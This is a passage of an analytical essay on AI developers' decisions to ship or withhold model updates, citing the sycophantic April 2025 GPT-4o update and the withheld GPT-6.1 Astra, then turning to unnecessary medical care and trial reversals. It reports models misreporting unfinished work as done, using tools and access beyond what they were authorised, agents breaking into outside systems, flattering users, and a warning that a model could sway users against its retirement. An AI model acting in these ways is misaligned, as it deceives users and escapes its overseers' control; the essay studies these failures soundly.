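A developer that finds many negative flips can try to remove them before deciding whether to ship. Engineers can use *distillation*, training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one did well. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for the updated model. Where the model with the add-on predicted the next piece of text correctly, they trained it to resemble the updated model without the add-on, and where it was wrong, they trained it to resemble the old model. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

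Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a new model should make the same mistakes as the old one where it can't do better, because users may have learned to work around them.

Another approach limits negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that tried to improve accuracy in an update while keeping the rate of negative flips at zero or below a fixed number. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image recognition, warns that protecting what a model already recognises may make it worse at learning new categories.

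Sending risky questions back to the old model has had little success so far. Sheng and Lu highlight three cases in which they sent back a tenth of the questions, and only one showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, switching to the old model's answers introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

### When users lose a familiar model

Accuracy tests don't capture everything users lose. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users protested over work as well as attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* found that about 13% of posts described depending on GPT-4o for practical purposes, such as a creative business, and 6% expressed both dependence and attachment. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so a few very committed people wrote many of them.

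Users disagreed about whether the new model was worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, quotes one person who missed the old model's warmth "like a friend of my heart" and another who found the new one sometimes better and sometimes not. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT and concluded that something other than empathy had changed, although many users had called GPT-4o's successors cold. Users can miss a familiar style even if the new model scores just as high for empathy on a clinical test.

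Users' attachment to a model is not always a good reason to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. On that view, the strength of the protest against retiring GPT-4o was a sign of a problem with the model. A developer should therefore ask why people want to keep the current model before counting their wishes in its favour.

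OpenAI responded by bringing GPT-4o back as an option within days while keeping GPT-5. This helped users who missed the old model without taking the new one from everyone else, so the episode is better evidence for keeping old models available for a while than for not releasing new ones. GPT-4o's return was temporary, as OpenAI later announced that it would end other companies' API access to the model in February 2026.

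### From web pages to AI models

We should expect a larger share of candidate models than of web changes to be improvements, so we can't use web companies' success rates to estimate how many candidates are worth shipping. AI developers usually test a candidate's parts before combining them. A new model may also bring abilities the old one lacked, whereas most web changes move a metric by a fraction of a percent.

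The web rates are more useful for judging the individual adjustments inside a candidate. Suppose one adjustment in ten helps and, as in Kohavi and colleagues' method, 78% of the adjustments that pass the developer's tests are real improvements. If a candidate combines ten adjustments that passed, about two probably do nothing useful, and the chance that all ten help is 8%. The candidate may still be clearly better than the current model. But each useless adjustment could cause a regression that nobody measured, so removing the useless adjustments could be better than shipping or rejecting the whole candidate.

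At web companies, deciding not to ship a change can also be routine. If only one in ten of Google's experiments leads to a business change, keeping the existing product is the normal result, and a team whose idea fails can test another the following week. A team that has spent months training one model has no other candidates ready to test, so the same decision is harder to accept.

Outside researchers can usually compare only the model versions that developers released. Their comparisons can show that a released version got worse at something, but not how often developers reject an update for that reason.

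## Case reports: one update shipped over doubts, others declined or held back

Outsiders rarely learn how a developer weighed the evidence for and against releasing a model update. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of one such decision in May 2025, a week after it had released and then withdrawn an update to GPT-4o. Before the release, the company had considered keeping the existing model. In September 2026 it faced a similar choice and decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

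### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined several changes in the update, each of which had seemed to help when tested separately. They included better use of user feedback, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them.

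The updated model was too *sycophantic*, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

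An example with invented numbers shows how changes can pass their tests separately and fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings have a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.6, so training still favours honesty. A second signal with the same scores and weight as the ratings would give the same result if added alone, so engineers testing either one separately would find nothing wrong. With both added, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.7, so training favours flattery.

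In OpenAI's review of the combined model, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

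The company then had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version.

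In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that seriously affects only one in 100,000 of those users affects 5,000 people.

### Why good test results were misleading

The A/B test was a poor way to detect sycophancy because users liked the sycophantic answers. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups to help judge it. A sycophantic model would do well on such a test, perhaps better than an honest one.

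Suppose one candidate in ten has a fault that users enjoy. If 80% of sound candidates and 90% of faulty ones do well in the A/B test, a good result raises the chance of such a fault from 10% to 11%. If some testers also feel uneasy about 20% of sound candidates and 60% of faulty ones, their unease raises the chance from 11% to 27%. On these figures, a few testers' vague impressions are much more informative about the fault than the behaviour of thousands of users.

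The usefulness of testers' doubts depends mainly on how often they have doubts about a candidate that turns out to be fine. If they doubt half of all sound candidates, their unease hardly helps identify the bad ones. OpenAI didn't publish that rate, and testers' remarks may seem more perceptive after a failure than they did at the time. The company called the release "the wrong call", but one bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable given the evidence then available.

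Even with a 27% chance of a fault, keeping the current model was not necessarily the best alternative to shipping. In the earlier worked example, a candidate gained 1 unit a day for 60 days, and a hidden harm would subtract 40 units a day for the 3 days the developer took to find it. At 27%, shipping is worth about 27 units, holding the candidate for 14 days is worth about 33, and keeping the current model is worth zero. But holding is worth 33 only if the extra tests find the fault. If they find nothing, it only shortens the candidate's time in use and is worth about 13. OpenAI would have needed to spend those two weeks turning the testers' unease into a test, perhaps by asking them which answers had bothered them and checking how often the current model gave similar ones.

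In its account, OpenAI mentions only withholding the update or launching it. A reviewer who thinks those are the only choices may reasonably refuse to abandon weeks of work over a few colleagues' dislike of a model's tone. A short delay to answer a specific question is much easier to justify.

People who favour quick releases can also cite this episode as support. Within two days of wide use, OpenAI found the fault its review had missed, and it soon returned users to the earlier version, which is how iterative deployment should work. But OpenAI caught it this quickly partly because the fault was conspicuous. If the update had been only slightly more agreeable than its predecessor, users might have gone on liking it for months.

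### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. Under this policy, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April 2025 update.

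OpenAI also promised to find faults earlier. It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. Sometimes it would also let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to announce such changes in future and explain their known limitations.

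OpenAI's first statement also described a plan to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when training on feedback. This could help if people tire of flattery, but some may stay satisfied with a flattering model for years. A developer also needs to check whether the answers are true and the advice is good.

OpenAI promised to act on testers' judgement but did not specify how serious their doubts would have to be or who could overrule them. A manager could listen carefully to uneasy testers and still ship the update without breaking the new policy. OpenAI also warned that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use would still help it find problems.

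OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much discretion the promise left. The company released the update even though it had regressed in simulated conversations about self-harm, again giving reassuring evidence from users more weight than a worrying result from its own tests. But this time it had measured the problem and disclosed it, which it had not done for sycophancy in 2025.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

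OpenAI meant GPT-6.1 Astra to power both ChatGPT and Codex, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", meaning that it put more effort into its tasks. But it fell short on staying within what the user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both.

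Gangwar (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

The same training may have produced both the improvement and the faults. If an assistant lacks permission to open a file it needs, a less persistent model stops and reports the problem, whereas a more persistent one looks for a way around the restriction. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks could encourage this persistence, but also false claims to have finished. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. If the improvement and the faults do come from the same training,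 engineers can't easily remove the faults without losing the improvement.

Inaccurate reports can also cancel out the benefit of a more capable model. Suppose a user gives each model 100 tasks, each of which would take a person an hour. The current model finishes 80 and reports the other 20 as failed. The candidate finishes 90 but reports five of its ten failures as done. The extra finished tasks save the user ten hours, but the user must now check all 95 tasks reported as done to find the five that aren't, which takes almost 16 hours at ten minutes each. A user who doesn't check will rely on five tasks that were never finished.

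OpenAI was also comparing the candidate with a good current model, GPT-6 Astra. At its release, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. A candidate could therefore be worse than GPT-6 Astra on these measures and still be no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. Jain described the failure as not meeting a bar, which suggests a fixed standard, while Kanchwala's report is about a comparison with the previous version. The two standards can give different answers, because a developer that uses only a fixed bar could release a series of slightly worse models, going from very safe to barely acceptable.

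### Why OpenAI shipped one model and declined the other

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for shipping | Good offline tests, and users in the A/B test liked it | More persistent, and better at demanding tasks |
| Evidence against | Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off | Worse than the current model on authorised scope and honest reporting |
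| Did OpenAI measure the fault before release? | No | Yes |
| Decision | Ship, then roll back | No-op |

The clearest difference is that by September 2026 OpenAI had tests for the faults that mattered. People who wanted to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could show that it was worse than the model already in service, while those who objected to shipping the GPT-4o update had only an impression to offer. Test results also make it easier to explain to colleagues and customers why an update wasn't shipped.

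For the same reason, the GPT-6.1 decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI has kept its hardest promise, which was to block launches on testers' judgement even when the measurements were favourable. In this case, important measurements were unfavourable. A better test would be a candidate that had excellent scores but that experienced testers disliked.

Recent events probably mattered too. Stanciuc recounts that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After these incidents, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend releasing a model it knew was more likely to exceed its authority. NPR reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week and would resume only when it was confident it had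 additional safeguards.

The likely harm also differed. In April 2025 it was bad advice and misplaced encouragement, which can be serious but usually requires a person to act on it. GPT-6.1 Astra could act on its own in other people's files and accounts. It's impossible to tell from two decisions how much each of these differences contributed. If OpenAI had found the same test results without a recent break-in to explain to the public, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning.

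### GPT-6.2 and the missing comparison

OpenAI kept releasing other models after it decided not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to two of them on October 7, nine days after the decision. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on November 17. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra model.

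In its launch announcement for GPT-6.2, OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks with less generated text. The launch shows that OpenAI considered the model good enough to release. To know whether the company fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, we would need scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests.

OpenAI has changed some of those tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists two tests of whether the model deceives users, one on coding and one with a broken search tool. The October document keeps the search test but replaces the coding test with one called Blocker Deception, which also appears in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new test may be better, especially if engineers designed it after seeing a candidate mislead people. But OpenAI can't use it to measure progress since September without also running it on the earlier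 models.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to compare because developers publish a system card when they release a model, so a declined model normally has none. The public therefore gets a long document about a model the developer considers safe enough, and perhaps a few sentences about one it doesn't. OpenAI could correct this by publishing a short version of the card for a declined candidate, with its scores next to the current model's. Other developers could then check their own models for the same faults.

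Higher scores for a successor would not prove that the problem was fixed either. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Barez wanted evidence that the improvement extends beyond those tests. For example, a model could learn to report its work accurately in a familiar coding exercise and still mislead a user about a hotel booking.

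### Delays, restricted releases and internal models in 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception in 2026. In the other well-known cases, the developer released the model later, released it to selected users, or may never have considered it for release.

| Model | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed its work in August and released the model in September | Delay, then restricted release, then wider release |
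| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave selected users access, then released a safer version more widely | Restricted release, then release of a different version |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Staff used it heavily, and Anthropic had no plan to release it | Unclear |
| An unnamed OpenAI model | OpenAI deactivated it after the Hugging Face break-in | Unclear |

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it was slowing GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that the company was introducing isolated test environments and monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations 27 days after the announcement but, according to Axios, limited its most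 powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI released a model able to break into well-protected systems and then declined one that mainly misreported its work. A developer can do a lot about the danger of break-ins without changing the model, by checking who its users are, blocking certain requests and watching for misuse. Those measures do less about a model that misleads honest users about ordinary tasks. Monitoring may catch some unauthorised actions, but the developer usually has to retrain the model to correct its conduct, and the retrained model is a new candidate. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to lead to a delay or a restricted release, while faults in a model's own behaviour give a developer more reason to decline the update.

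Anthropic's treatment of Mythos is harder to classify. The company first limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. In June it released a safer version more widely, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management, research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Everyone else had to wait for this version, so for them the result was close to a decision not to ship the original. But Anthropic had still released the original to some users and earned money and experience from it.

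Model 2 may not count as a candidate for release. Anthropic used it heavily inside the company and had no plan to release it. If nobody proposed releasing it, then nobody declined to, and it belongs with the research models that every developer builds. If managers considered a release and decided to keep the model for internal use, then they declined to ship an update, and users saw no change. It is unclear which of these happened.

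A company can also hold back a model for selfish reasons. Even if a strong model might be good for users, the company may keep it to itself because it costs too much to run for millions of people, or because competitors could learn from its answers. An outsider who counted every unreleased model as a sign of caution would mistake some of these self-interested decisions for cautious ones.

### Are these announcements publicity?

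A developer that says it has built something too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful its technology is, so some people suspect that such announcements are partly marketing. The suspicion is most plausible when the stated danger is an impressive ability, as with Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Customers who hear that a model can break into well-protected systems may reasonably expect it to be good at their programming work too.

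This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI had to admit that its newest model was more likely to mislead users, which is bad publicity for a product that customers trust with their files. The company also gave up a launch that, as Gangwar pointed out, it could have announced the next day at its annual developer conference.

The timing gives sceptics some grounds for doubt. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown that month, and executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, when a visible act of restraint would have been useful. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, writes that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Journal* had reported it, which might suggest the company was not seeking attention. But Jain had given the *Journal* an interview, so OpenAI had at least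 cooperated with the article.

A decision not to ship a dishonest model can be right even if the company also wanted good publicity, because it protects users whatever the motive. The motive matters mainly for predicting the developer's next decision. A company that declines models for the praise has little reason to decline a routine update that nobody is waiting for. If it has a reputation for caution, it may also be tempted to describe an ordinary business decision, such as dropping a model that was too expensive, as a safety measure.

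Most of the experts who responded to the GPT-6.1 decision approved of it but wanted more than the company's word. Barez called it great news that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the decision was made. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

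Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is persuasive if OpenAI knew the new model had a serious fault that the current one lacked. But every language model sometimes misreports its work, and there is no agreed rate at which this becomes as unacceptable as failing brakes. A closer comparison might be a carmaker whose new car is faster than last year's but takes longer to stop. Most people would still tell the carmaker to keep selling last year's car, but they would want to know how much longer the new one takes to stop.

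OpenAI had not given that information. Baronchelli acknowledged that the details released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He also warned that ordinary tests may miss a danger, since his research has found that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, and that group size can change the outcome. An agent that slightly exceeds its authority could be a small problem alone but a much larger one when hundreds work together.

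### Declined models that nobody hears about

The public examples cannot show how often developers decline a candidate. Suppose a developer reviews 25 candidates in a year, ships 20 and declines five, but only one refusal becomes public. Outsiders who see 20 releases and one refusal would estimate that the developer declines about 5% of its candidates, when it actually declines 20%.

The error could also be small, or zero if the developer declined only the candidate that became public. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, because declining a candidate leaves users with the model they already had, while a release produces notes, a system card, and complaints.

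Outsiders usually learn about an unreleased model because of some other event. GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned launch date and drew a reporter's attention. Another OpenAI model became known because of the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that this model, which OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named, played a key role in the attack and that the company later deactivated it. It may have been a candidate for release or only a research model, so this case can't be counted as a decision not to ship.

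The known cases are therefore unusual, involving powerful models, large companies and dramatic faults. If a team quietly dropped a minor update because it had become slightly worse at French, the news would not report it, though most decisions not to ship may be of this kind. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra therefore doesn't show that developers decline models only when the danger is serious.

Developers could fill much of this gap by publishing how many candidates they reviewed each year and how many they released, delayed or declined. They would need a fixed definition of a candidate, or a developer could look cautious by counting every abandoned experiment as a declined model. A reasonable rule would count a candidate once the developer has combined its changes into a model and started the release review. Developers would not have to reveal what each declined model could do.

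### Risks that remain inside the company

Declining to release a model protects users only from its direct effects, because staff may still use it to write software, analyse data or help train its successor. Jain acknowledged this when announcing the GPT-6.1 decision, telling reporters that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

Fortune reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and the unnamed, unreleased model were both involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, which had not agreed to this use of either model. Withholding the unreleased model from the public would not have protected Hugging Face, because the risk to people outside the developer depended on whether a model under test could reach their systems.

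Using a declined model internally can also be sensible. Researchers need to study GPT-6.1 Astra to learn why it misreported its work, and they can do so in an isolated, closely monitored environment. The risk is greater if the company treats the model as an ordinary tool. Staff who know that it sometimes overstates what it has done may check its work carefully at first but less carefully after a few months. If they use it to prepare training data or tests for the next model, some of its faults could pass to a model that the company releases.

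### When a no-op is easier

OpenAI gave up little by deciding not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra. Its current model was 25 days old, it had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, and a replacement arrived 50 days later. A developer with a year-old model and customers leaving for a rival would have found the decision much harder.

However, OpenAI may not have known how soon the replacement would come. It had just paused training of its most advanced models and had made restarting depend on better safeguards, not a set date. A long pause would have left GPT-6 Astra in service for many months, so the refusal may have seemed a bigger sacrifice then than it does in hindsight. But OpenAI had already told customers and investors to expect slower progress, which may have made another disappointment easier to announce.

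Keeping the current model would have been at least as easy in April 2025. Users had a working version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored without difficulty a few days later. OpenAI had been releasing major updates roughly every ten weeks, so another would probably have followed soon. It also expected most people to find this update fairly subtle. Holding the update back would have denied users a small improvement for a couple of months, and hardly anyone outside the company would have known.

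OpenAI shipped the update anyway. A developer loses little by holding back an update when its current model is good and new candidates arrive often, but reviewers still need a reason to do so. In 2025 the only reason was that a few experienced people thought the model felt wrong, and OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh their opinion against thousands of satisfied users.

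## How much medical treatment is unnecessary, and how that is known

AI developers don't publish how often they ship an update they shouldn't have. Medicine has better evidence on the equivalent question of how often doctors give *low-value care*, meaning tests or treatments that bring a patient little or no benefit, or more harm than benefit. Researchers have surveyed doctors, searched insurance records and run trials in which some patients went without the treatment. These methods give very different answers, and only the trials can show that a treatment doctors believe in is low-value.

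### Asking doctors

*Overtreatment in the United States* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 2,106 US doctors in early 2014. The doctors' median estimate was that 20.6% of care in their own specialty was unnecessary. The figure was 24.9% for tests, 22.0% for prescriptions and 11.1% for procedures such as operations. About 5% of the doctors thought that no care was unnecessary, while 27% put the share at 30% or more.

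The doctors also chose the main reasons for unnecessary care across the country:

| Reason | Doctors who chose it |
|---|---|
| Fear of malpractice suits | 84.7% |
| Pressure or requests from patients | 59.0% |
| Difficulty getting a patient's earlier records | 38.2% |
| Pressure from the institution or its managers | 20.8% |
| Pressure from colleagues | 11.8% |
| Doctors' own financial security | 9.2% |

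Few doctors named money as a main reason for unnecessary treatment, yet 70.8% believed that doctors are more likely to perform unnecessary procedures when they profit from them. Both answers could be sincere if money is a real but smaller cause. But fear of lawsuits is also a more comfortable explanation for a doctor to give. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that only 2–3% of patients harmed by negligence sue, and that urology practices able to send patients to their own radiotherapy service were 29% more likely to prescribe radiotherapy.

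Doctors in newer surveys also report that overtreatment is common. Raudasoja, Tikkinen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on low-value care and barriers to de-implementation among primary care physicians*, surveyed 1,505 doctors in Austria, Finland, Greece, Italy, Japan and Sweden. Of these, 81% said overtreatment was a problem in their country's health care, but only 50% said it was a problem in their own practice. Two percent thought it was worse in their own practice than in the country as a whole, fewer than would be expected if doctors judged themselves accurately.

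The most widely cited obstacle to reducing low-value care was patients' expectation that "something will be done", which 85% of doctors rated at least moderately important. 79% said the same of the fear of diagnosing or treating too little. In *Perceptions of the usefulness of Choosing Wisely among general practitioners in Norway*, 42% of 900 family doctors received requests every day that they considered unnecessary, but more than half said they could often persuade the patient to go without.

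How much doctors blame money also depends on how the question is worded. In *Evaluation of the German living guideline*, 91.5% of 626 German family doctors agreed that overuse results from the wrong financial incentives. That statement is about the payment system, whereas the US doctors were judging how much their profession's own finances mattered. Two-thirds of the German doctors also knew patients harmed by overuse.

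All these surveys depend on who replies and what they are willing to admit. In the US survey, 70% of invited doctors took part, but more than half were still in training. In the six-country survey, only one in ten replied, and doctors who already worried about overtreatment may have been keener to answer. In *Norwegian general practitioners' and radiologists' perspectives*, Kjelle, Andersen and colleagues (2024) found that 91% of 58 family doctors did admit ordering scans they thought unhelpful. But even honest answers miss unnecessary treatments that doctors believe work.

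### Counting low-value care in records

Insurance claims show what doctors did. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, looked for 47 low-value services in 2018 to 2020 claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They estimated that Medicare spent $3.6 billion a year on these services and patients spent another $0.8 billion. Together, that is about $67 a year for each person in the programme.

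This is far smaller than an older estimate from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which Lyu and colleagues quote. The Institute estimated that unnecessary services across US health care cost $210 billion a year. The gap is partly because Medicare covers only some patients, but probably mainly because the estimates count different things. Most low-value care isn't on a list of 47 services, and much of it can't be clearly identified from a claim.

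Kim and Fendrick also chose strict definitions to avoid counting care that patients needed. They normally classed a blood test to screen for prostate cancer as low-value in men aged 70 or over, but not if the man had a family history of the disease or an earlier abnormal result. They also left out follow-on care, although an earlier study they cite found that each dollar spent on low-value prostate screening led to another $6 of related care.

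Comparisons between published percentages can mislead for similar reasons. *De-implementation of low-value care* (Raudasoja, 2025) gives estimates of total waste in US health care ranging from 20% to 27% of spending, while a few measurable low-value services account for 3–8%. Waste includes more than unnecessary treatment, so the higher range does not confirm the US doctors' similar figure of 20.6%. The Institute of Medicine attributed only $210 billion of $750 billion in excess spending to unnecessary services.

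Which patients are counted matters just as much. *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan* analysed the records of 2.5 million patients, of whom 10.9% received at least one low-value service in a year. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for colds and similar infections 5 times per 100 patients overall, but 23 times per 100 patients who had such an infection. The first figure is needed to estimate the total cost, while the second is more relevant to a patient with a cold.

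Closer observation tends to find more low-value care. Raudasoja cites a US study in which researchers read patients' charts and judged over half of antibiotic prescriptions unnecessary, far more than others had estimated from databases. In western China, researchers sent *standardised patients*, people trained to present a particular illness, to local clinics. These patients encountered unnecessary tests or drugs in 57% of 242 visits, according to *The effect of overuse by primary healthcare institutions on medical expenses*. *DRG payment, financial signals, and low-value hospitalizations in China* used insurance records and classed 6% of hospital admissions in 2024 as low-value. The two figures could both be right, because the first counts any visit with at least one unnecessary test or drug, while the second counts only admissions that were low-value as a whole.

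Doctors can also change what they write down. Kim and Fendrick warn that if Medicare stopped paying for head scans after fainting, some doctors might record that the same scan followed a fall. And a search of claims can find only services that somebody has already identified as low-value, and identifying them usually requires a trial.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

Many patients who feel better after treatment would have improved without it, because people tend to see a doctor when their symptoms are at their worst. Some also feel better because they expect to. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of the treatment by choosing at random who gets it and giving everyone else a *placebo*, such as an inactive pill or a sham operation. Natural recovery and expectation then affect both groups, so any difference beyond chance comes from the treatment.

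The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs in heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats. Doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden death. Researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

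An ordinary doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. Among 20 such patients, we would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. Heart attack survivors sometimes die whatever their doctor does, so one more death would not have looked suspicious, and at each check-up the doctor would have seen that the drug was controlling the extra heartbeats.

Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, also describe a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on heart rhythm differently. Researchers stopped the trial early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

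People can also apply such a result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in CAST but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with quite different heart conditions. Harm in one group of patients is a reason for caution with others, but it doesn't show that they would suffer the same harm.

### Stents and sham operations

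Placebo operations are harder to set up than placebo pills, but they can be just as informative. Doctors often treat stable angina (chest pain that typically comes on with exertion) by inserting a small tube called a stent to hold open a narrowed artery. Patients usually say they feel better afterwards.

In *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*, published in 2018, researchers at five UK sites spent six weeks improving patients' medication, then gave 105 patients a stent and 95 a sham procedure. Six weeks later, the stent group's exercise time had improved by 16.6 seconds more than the sham group's. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9 seconds worse to 42 seconds better, so the trial did not show that stents helped. Yet heart scans showed that the stents had improved blood supply to the heart muscle, according to *A Narrative Review of Revascularization in Chronic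 Coronary Syndrome/Disease*.

Critics objected that few patients in practice take as much medication as those in ORBITA, who were taking an average of three angina drugs, according to *Long-acting nitrate use before and after revascularization to evaluate angina*. In the follow-up trial, ORBITA-2, 301 patients stopped taking their angina drugs (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023, *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*). Each patient wore headphones playing music and was sedated until they stopped responding to voice or touch. The placebo group then stayed sedated for at least 15 minutes without getting a stent, and the staff who looked after patients afterwards didn't know who had received one.

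This time stents helped. After 12 weeks, patients with a stent averaged 0.3 episodes of angina a day, compared with 0.7 in the placebo group, and could exercise for about a minute longer. A single drug at full dose gives a similar gain in exercise time. In a trial three decades earlier, in which patients knew whether they had undergone the procedure, widening the artery with a balloon seemed to add 96 seconds. Some of that larger benefit was probably a placebo effect, though the two trials also used different techniques.

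The results of the two ORBITA trials are consistent. ORBITA-2 found that stents reduced angina in patients taking little or no medication, while the first trial found no clear benefit when several drugs were already controlling the condition. Even in ORBITA-2, 59% of the patients who received a stent still had symptoms. Rajkumar and colleagues point out that guidelines reserving stents for people whom drugs haven't helped enough may limit them to the patients with the least to gain.

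### How often trials overturn accepted practice

Other studies have also overturned established practices, as CAST did. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) searched every original article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 for *reversals*, meaning studies that found an established practice to be no better than a lesser treatment. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive, according to HospiMedica's *reversal of established medical practice common*. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) later found 396 reversals.

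All 146 practices were in standard use when researchers tested them, so the count shows that doctors' general agreement is a poor substitute for a trial. It doesn't follow that 40% of medicine is useless, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and a leading journal may be more likely to publish surprising results.

### Waiting as a treatment plan

Sometimes the best comparison is between immediate treatment and careful waiting. The ProtecT trial made this comparison for prostate cancer that had not spread, which often grows so slowly that a man dies of something else first. Between 1999 and 2009, UK researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or *active monitoring*.

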